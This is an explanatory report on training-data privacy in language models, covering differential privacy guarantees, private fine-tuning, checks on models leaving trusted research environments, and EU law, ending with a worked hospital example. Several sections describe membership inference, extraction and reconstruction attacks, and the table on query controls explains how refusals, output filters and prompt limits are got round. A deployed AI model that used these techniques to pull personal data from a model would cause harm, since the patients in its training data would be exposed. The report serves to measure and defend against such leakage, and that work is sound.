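Membership tests worked best with canaries that were more random than those that worked best for reconstruction tests, and larger adapters could memorise more random text. An audit with one type of canary may therefore underestimate one of the two risks. Auditors can also insert several copies of an email to measure how protection declines, and this exposes no real person because the emails are invented. Mitchell and colleagues mainly studied training without differential privacy, but the same tests apply to training with it. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a software library with auditing tools alongside the clipping and noise components that Google used for VaultGemma.

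### Whether a large ε still protects anyone

Many differentially private models have an ε well above 2, and critics regard such guarantees as nearly meaningless. At ε = 10, including one record can make an output 22,000 times as likely. An observer who thought there was a 1 percent chance that a patient's note was in the training data could be 99.5 percent sure after seeing such an output.

The same ε still limits the probability of extracting a unique nine-digit number to about 1 in 45,000, ignoring δ. Balle and colleagues make this argument for reconstruction in general. In their experiments on image classifiers, their best reconstruction attack failed even at values of ε far too large to prevent membership inference. They also proved that ε can grow with the number of values in a record, though more slowly, and still protect against reconstruction if the attacker doesn't already know too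 much about the record. A large ε can therefore guarantee protection against reconstruction of a whole medical note without guaranteeing any for a yes-or-no fact such as HIV status.

Protection in practice also seems to be stronger than the proofs guarantee. Che and colleagues fine-tuned models at ε values from 0.05 to 16 with up to eight copies of each canary. Adding a canary changed the model's score for it by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they extracted no canaries. Without differential privacy, eight copies changed the score by 0.552. At ε = 16 with eight copies, the formal limit is too high to rule anything out, so it does not explain the result. One probable reason is that the accounting allows for an attacker who sees every step of training, while a real one sees only the finished model.

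*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) reports that two training methods with the same ε can differ in how well they resist reconstruction of their training data. It derives tighter limits on reconstruction from the training settings, which suggests that developers should publish the noise level, batch size and number of steps along with ε.

Brown and colleagues accept that actual leakage is usually lower than the proven limit, but they argue that having a proof is the main reason to choose differential privacy over less formal methods, because attacks keep improving. This is a decisive objection to calling a model private at ε = 16 just because nobody has extracted anything from it. The objection is weaker when the developer states which secrets the proof covers and how hard to guess they must be for it to apply.

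### Private fine-tuning of an unprotected model

Training from scratch with differential privacy has such serious drawbacks that many researchers start with a model trained on public web text and apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that this works well for language models, with only modest losses in usefulness. The benefit can be much larger for images. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, a model first trained on four billion web images achieved 86.8 percent accuracy at ε = 1, compared with about 39 percent at ε = 8 for the best private training from scratch.

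Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object in *Position* to calling such models private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chat messages with ε = 0.1, a very strong guarantee. A user named Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model correctly completes it. The company's guarantee still holds, because the number came from the web text on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 really had memorised his number, which he had once included in documents sent to the government.

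In the extraction limit, p<sub>0</sub> was already close to 1 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added almost nothing to the risk, and the company had promised only that. *VaultGemma* makes the same criticism, saying that private fine-tuning alone can create "a false sense of security".

Tramèr and colleagues dispute the view that the harm occurred when Peter's details went online, not when someone trained a model on them. They argue that a model can spread information far beyond its original setting, and compare this to doxing, where someone gathers a person's scattered public details and posts them in one place. They also point out that people don't always publish their own data. GPT-2's training text included a private online conversation that its participants probably didn't know anyone had recorded.

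Tramèr and colleagues doubt that it would help if companies explained what the guarantee covers, since people already find differential privacy hard to understand without having to sort their data into protected and unprotected kinds. They suggest pretraining only on carefully selected text or text whose authors have agreed to its use, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether the resulting models would be as good.

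They also question the evidence that private fine-tuning works so well. Every category in CIFAR-10, a common test for private image classifiers, also occurs in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has little left to learn from the supposedly private images. Medical records may have much less in common with the web. A revised version of their paper acknowledges that later work achieved good results on chest X-rays, but that work included no comparison to show how much the pretraining had helped.

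Private fine-tuning does protect the users' chat messages, and Tramèr and colleagues don't deny this. They object to the label "a private model", which suggests a guarantee that Peter W. never had. An accurate description is "fine-tuned on your messages with ε = 0.1".

### Whether text has a natural unit of privacy

VaultGemma's guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens. Google's software packed documents into these sequences to make training efficient, so one sequence can contain several short documents or a piece of a long one. Someone who wrote ten blog posts may have text in ten or more sequences.

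One remedy is to treat all of a user's data as a single unit. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) did this because a person may type the same sensitive phrase several times, and *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) tests the approach for fine-tuning.

Brown and colleagues think this is the best of the usual choices but still not enough. Suppose Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob later tells Charlie. Removing all of Alice's messages leaves what Bob wrote. Extending her unit to every conversation she took part in would still leave out Bob's conversation with Charlie. In the Enron emails, one employee sent their wife's social security number to a colleague, so the number was in text she had neither written nor received.

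Brown and colleagues also reject the idea that information becomes less sensitive as more people share it. More than 300 journalists worked in secret for over a year on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. If each journalist had been a separate unit with ε = 2, a secret they had all written about would have had a group ε of over 600. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to be fully public.

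Later researchers have tried to define better units. In *It's My Data Too* (2025), an email can belong to several people, not only to its sender as in the usual approach, and the guarantee covers all the emails linked to any one of them. *User-Entity Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models* (2022) protects sensitive entities mentioned in the text as well as the users who supply it. Either approach could protect the Enron employee's wife, but only if someone had first recognised that the email was about her. Removing names from text has the same difficulty. Larger units also let each person affect more of the training data, so the developer must add more noise or leave some of the text out.

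Brown and colleagues accept that differential privacy works well when a person's secrets appear only in that person's own data, as they usually do in a search history. The hospital's notes nearly meet this condition because each patient has one note, but even these notes overlap. A man's note may record that his daughter has breast cancer, and a guarantee that covers her note separately does not remove that sentence from his.

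## Checking a trained model before release

Hospitals and statistical offices often let researchers analyse detailed confidential records only inside a secure facility, usually called a trusted research environment in Britain. Researchers cannot take results away until staff have checked them. Staff developed these checks for tables and regressions, but some researchers now want to take out trained models as well.

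### What a human checker looks for

Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, describe the Five Safes, a set of protections that many facilities use:

- **Safe data:** staff remove or replace names and supply only the detail a project needs.
- **Safe projects:** the facility approves each project and its use of the data.
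- **Safe people:** researchers have training and authorisation.
- **Safe settings:** the computer system blocks unauthorised access and copying.
- **Safe outputs:** staff check every result before it leaves.

Once a table is published, the patients' privacy depends mostly on how well the staff checked it, because its readers have had no training and signed no agreement.

Checkers start with simple rules, such as a threshold rule, which sets a minimum number of people for each cell of a table. For *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 people about how their facilities work. Seven reported a minimum of five people per cell, two reported a minimum of ten, and eight said the minimum depended on the study.

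A dominance rule limits how much of a total can come from the largest contributors. Suppose ten firms have combined sales of $100 million, and two of them account for $92 million. Either of the two can subtract its own sales from the total and estimate the other's to within $8 million. A rule requiring the top two to supply less than 90 percent of a total would block publication of this one.

A regression must use more records than it has estimated coefficients, usually at least ten more. With 12 patients and 12 coefficients, the equation would normally fit every patient exactly and so reveal their values instead of a general pattern.

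Many facilities treat these rules as guidelines. For example, zeros in a table are usually suspect, but it does no harm to report that nobody born without an organ developed cancer in that organ. Researchers who want an exception must justify it and show that the output is safe and important.

Checkers also have to account for what the facility has already released. A count of 26 patients and a later count of 27 would each pass a threshold of ten, but together they isolate the new patient. Preen and colleagues' software runs the basic checks while researchers work, but it does not yet compare one table with another.

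### Why nobody can read a weights file

A checker can count the contributors to a table cell but not to a weight in a neural network, since every training record may have helped to set it. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi et al., 2021) explains that a saved model contains its design, its weights and often its training settings. A person may be able to read the settings, but most models are too complex to check by hand, so finding nothing disclosive in the file is not evidence that it is safe.

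Some simpler models store training records explicitly. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, classifies a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so exporting the model also exports the patient records it was trained on.

A dishonest researcher could also hide records in a neural network. Changing a weight from 0.013628 to 0.013647 would hardly affect the model's output, but the last two digits could record a patient's age, 47. A model with 20 million weights could hold 20 million such numbers.

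In Kavianpour and colleagues' interviews, five participants said their facilities allowed the export of AI models, eight said theirs prohibited it, and five would consider it in future. Nine said that algorithms, software and scripts were very hard to check because someone could hide individual records in them. None of the facilities knew of a tool for checking exported algorithms. Even so, 15 of the 22 participants saw no gaps in their export process. Jefferson and colleagues, who describe the survey as covering 14 British and six foreign facilities, judged that the manual checks were probably inadequate.

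Facilities still disagree about whether a trained model may leave. UK LLC, which holds data from long-running population studies, stated in May 2026 that no AI model may leave "under any circumstances", though it keeps the policy under review. By contrast, HIC staff assess a model by attacking it themselves, with full access to its weights, according to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*.

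### Checks before and after training

SACRO-ML, a free software package, is the most direct attempt to apply disclosure control to trained models. It checks a model's settings before training and attacks the finished model afterwards. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*.

The first check examines the settings used to train a model. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients into final groups, called leaves, using a series of questions, such as whether they are over 60. Standard software allows a leaf to contain one patient, which is as risky as a table cell with one contributor. The facility can set a higher minimum in a file that researchers cannot edit, and SACRO-ML warns researchers who go below it. It also detects when a researcher trains with a risky setting and then changes the recorded value to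 a safe one.

Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, found that the riskiest combinations of settings were much the same from one dataset to another. Risk was not correlated with accuracy, so researchers can avoid those settings without necessarily losing accuracy. Checking a model's settings first can save a facility from running LiRA, the membership attack with reference models, on models that it would reject anyway. Preen and Smith stress that passing such checks does not certify that a model is safe.

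After training, SACRO-ML runs simulated attacks, including LiRA. A facility cannot control which attacks people will use once a model is released, and some of them may not exist yet. The package therefore includes a worst-case membership attack, which trains a classifier to distinguish the model's outputs on the actual training records from its outputs on the test records. A real attacker would have less information and would have to learn the difference from substitute data.

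If even this attack fails, outsiders who see the same outputs will probably fail too. Smith and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on the risk, but the bound doesn't cover someone who examines the weights or compares the model with another version.

SACRO-ML also tests whether an attacker who knows all but one attribute in a patient's record could use the model to infer the missing one. The attack tries every possible value and records the model's confidence in its prediction each time. If one value gives clearly the highest confidence, the attack guesses that value. Otherwise it reports "don't know".

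A correct guess may only reflect a general pattern, so the package runs the same attack on test records that the model did not train on. It then calculates the attribute risk ratio:

ARR = share of training records guessed correctly / share of test records guessed correctly

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which patients will return within a month. It trained the model on 8,000 patients and kept 2,000 for testing.

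| Missing attribute | Correct guesses, training records | Correct guesses, test records | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 4,800 (60%) | 1,200 (60%) | 1.0 |
| Smoking | 2,400 (30%) | 500 (25%) | 1.2 |
| HIV status | 80 (1%) | 4 (0.2%) | 5.0 |

The attack guesses sex correctly for most patients, but it does equally well on people outside the training data, so these are population inferences. It rarely guesses HIV status correctly, but it does so five times as often for training patients as for test patients. It guessed correctly for 80 training patients and would have done so for only 16 at the test rate, so training on their records probably exposed the other 64. The ratio is lower for smoking, but the same calculation gives 400 patients, though most of them would mind this less than having their HIV status exposed.

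Smith and colleagues count any ratio above 1 as leakage. But about half of harmless attributes would have a ratio slightly above 1 by chance, so a facility also needs a test of statistical significance. The HIV ratio depends on only four correct guesses in the test group, and with eight it would have been 2.5. Because the ratio is an average, it can also miss the exposure of a single patient. If the model exposed the sex of one extra patient, correct guesses would rise from 4,800 to 4,801 and the ratio would still round to 1.0.

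### What is missing for language models

The September 2026 release of SACRO-ML supports classification models, which choose among a fixed set of answers. It lists membership and attribute attacks but no test for verbatim extraction. Researchers developed these methods for tables of data. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* sets large language models aside as less suitable for development in secure facilities.

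Rules for tables are also hard to apply to language models. Preen and Smith suggest counting a neural network's weights as coefficients, so that the number of training records must exceed the number of weights by at least ten. A hospital that trains an adapter with 20 million weights on 10,000 patients would fail this test. Llama 3 8B would pass because it has far fewer weights than pages of training text, but it could still have memorised many passages word for word.

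Preen and Smith also adapt the rule against revealing zeros. A model fails if it gives any possible answer a probability below k divided by the number of training records. With k = 10 and 10,000 records, the limit is 0.001. If each token counts as an answer, no language model could pass. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1,000 tokens can reach the limit, and in a vocabulary of 32,000 at least 31,000 would fall below it.

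DARE UK's *TransPECT* describes a 12-month project, led by the University of Edinburgh, to extend SACRO-ML to language models trained on text such as clinical notes. The project will also test differential privacy and unlearning as protections. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 28 recommendations, covering a project from its first design to the model's release, and identifies who is responsible for each. It sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data could be, so that a facility can focus most of its effort on the riskiest models.

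These checks may be necessary even when a hospital trains a model only briefly. NHS England (2024) trained RoBERTa, a language model that fills in hidden words, on patient notes and found it highly vulnerable to membership inference after a single pass through the data.

### Restricting queries instead of releasing weights

A facility can avoid part of the problem by keeping the model. Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* says researchers ask to export a model for three main reasons: to publish it so that others can reproduce their work, to train it further on outside data, or to use it in clinics. It argues that the model need not leave the facility in any of these cases.

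If users can only send prompts to a model, its operator can restrict what they ask and what they receive. Operators of statistical databases tried similar restrictions in the 1970s and 1980s.

| Database control | Language model control | What it stops | How attackers get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing queries about very few people | Training the model to refuse requests for private data | Direct requests | Indirect or reworded requests |
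| Leaving sensitive cells blank | Filtering out text that matches training records | Exact copies | Near-copies, summaries or translations |
| Limiting the number of answers | Limiting the number of prompts | Attacks that need many attempts | Several accounts, or text that takes few attempts |
| Auditing past queries | Monitoring prompts and replies | Recognisable attacks | Spreading an attack over users or time |

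Some statistical databases refused queries about groups below a minimum size, but attackers could get around this limit with trackers, which combine the answers to permitted queries. A language model's refusals have the same weakness if a user can extract a patient's note by asking for one harmless-looking sentence at a time.

Filters can also leak information by blocking text. Suppose a user pastes in a discharge letter and asks the model to repeat it. If the system blocks this letter but repeats similar invented ones, the user learns that the letter is probably in the training data.

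Limiting the number of prompts works well against some attacks and hardly at all against others. At 1,000 prompts a day, extracting a passage that the model produces once in 100,000 attempts would probably take months, but one it produces once in seven attempts would take minutes. Membership inference may need only one measurement of a text's loss, so withholding token probabilities protects against it better than limiting prompts does.

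Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the operator's filters, logs or limits. Any training to refuse requests comes with the weights, but the user can remove it by further training, or avoid it by computing a text's probability directly instead of asking for a reply.

### What regulators and courts ask

European data protection law exempts anonymous data, so the legal duties for a model depend partly on whether its weights count as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each case separately.

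A model counts as anonymous only if it passes two tests. The first covers direct extraction, including probabilistic extraction, of personal data about the people in the training data. The second covers obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* explains that the likelihood of extraction must be "insignificant". Slides from the EDPB secretariat (2025) give the standard for both tests as "very unlikely" and list attacks that a developer should test against, including membership inference, regurgitation and reconstruction.

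Both tests concern people whose data went into the model. A model that correctly guessed from a stranger's writing that the stranger lives in Doha could therefore still count as anonymous. In this respect the Board's approach is close to the with-and-without comparison. But it sets no numerical limit, so a developer must still decide whether one success in 100,000 attempts is insignificant. That should depend on whether attackers can make that many attempts. The opinion also mentions output filters as a possible safeguard when a company deploys a model, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*.

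The EU's Court of Justice has since made the meaning of personal data depend more on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), it held that records with codes instead of names can be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way to identify the people. By the same reasoning, a model's weights might be personal data only for some holders. That would not help a hospital much if it published the weights, since some people who downloaded them might know its patients.

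The law may change again. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), they would also state explicitly that developers may rely on a "legitimate interest", instead of people's consent, to train AI on personal data. That legal basis for training would not make the resulting weights anonymous. The proposals are not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

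The UK Information Commissioner's Office recognises that models can leak training data. Smith and colleagues complain that it offers general advice rather than practical guidance and tools, which is partly why they built SACRO-ML.

Courts and scholars also disagree about whether memorised text in a model's weights is a copy under copyright law. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* recounts that a Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. American courts have not decided the question, though the US Copyright Office regards anything contained in the weights as a copy. Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where someone can easily extract the work, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. Under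 that test, a memorised passage that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract would not count as a copy. The question matters for open models because everyone who downloads weights containing a copy of a book makes another copy.

### A worked check of a hospital's model

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a public language model to summarise clinical notes and wants to publish the resulting adapter. The figures in this example are invented.

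**Unit of privacy.** The hospital has 30,000 notes about 12,000 patients, so it chooses the patient as the unit of privacy. Before training, it randomly sets aside 2,000 patients with all their notes. Setting aside individual notes would have left many patients with notes in both groups, and the comparison would have underestimated what the model learned about them. The hospital also searches the other patients' notes for mentions of relatives and excludes from training any note that describes a set-aside patient.

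Anyone could download the adapter and the public model, calculate exact probabilities and make as many attempts as their computing resources allowed. The hospital considers two attackers in particular. One is an employer who has a copy of an employee's discharge letter and wants to confirm that the employee was a patient of this hospital. The other is a relative who has the first page of a letter and wants to know what is on the second page.

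The hospital first measures how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on each patient's notes, including those of 2,000 matched patients left out of training. At a threshold that flags 20 of these patients (1 percent), the test flags 600 of the 10,000 training patients (6 percent). An employer who thought there was a 10 percent chance that someone was in the training data could raise that estimate to 40 percent if the test flagged that person. This may be tolerable for a general hospital, but it would not be for an addiction clinic, where being in the training data implies treatment for addiction.

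Next, the hospital takes one note from each patient, gives the model the first 50 tokens and calculates the probability that it would produce the next 50. This probability is above 1 in 100,000 for 52 training patients and 8 set-aside patients (equivalent to 40 in 10,000). The difference could easily be due to chance, so on average the model seems to have memorised almost nothing.

Staff then read the 52 passages to look for worst-case records. Most are standard advice about medicines and follow-up appointments, as are all eight from the set-aside group. But three describe patients in recognisable detail, including a retired lighthouse keeper with a rare liver disease. The model produces that passage with probability 0.02 per attempt, so the relative would need about 114 attempts for a 90 percent chance of getting it.

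The hospital had also added notes about invented patients to the training data. The model reproduced none of the notes that appeared once, but several that appeared in twenty nearly identical versions. Sixty real patients, mostly on dialysis, had at least twenty similar notes. The hospital tested all of these patients' notes and found a fourth exposed patient.

**Earlier releases.** A year ago the hospital gave a university an earlier adapter. Fifteen patients in its training data have since had their records removed. The hospital can complete a note from one of the fifteen using the old adapter alone, and notes from three by comparing it with the new one. It therefore requires the university to delete the old adapter, as their contract allows, before anyone outside the hospital can use the new one.

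The hospital decides not to publish the adapter. It considers hosting the model for approved doctors at other hospitals, with a limit of 200 prompts a day and no access to probabilities. The limit would not protect the lighthouse keeper, because 114 attempts would fit within one day. The hospital therefore removes all the notes of the four exposed patients and retrains the model. It then repeats every test, because removing some records can expose others.

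If the new version passes, the hospital will host it under a contract that forbids attempts to identify patients. It will not publish the weights based on the same tests, because it could not take them back if someone found a better attack. Before publishing them, it would want to retrain the model with differential privacy, using the patient as the unit and an ε small enough to protect the secrets it cares about. It would also have to decide how to handle notes that describe other patients, which the guarantee would not fully cover.
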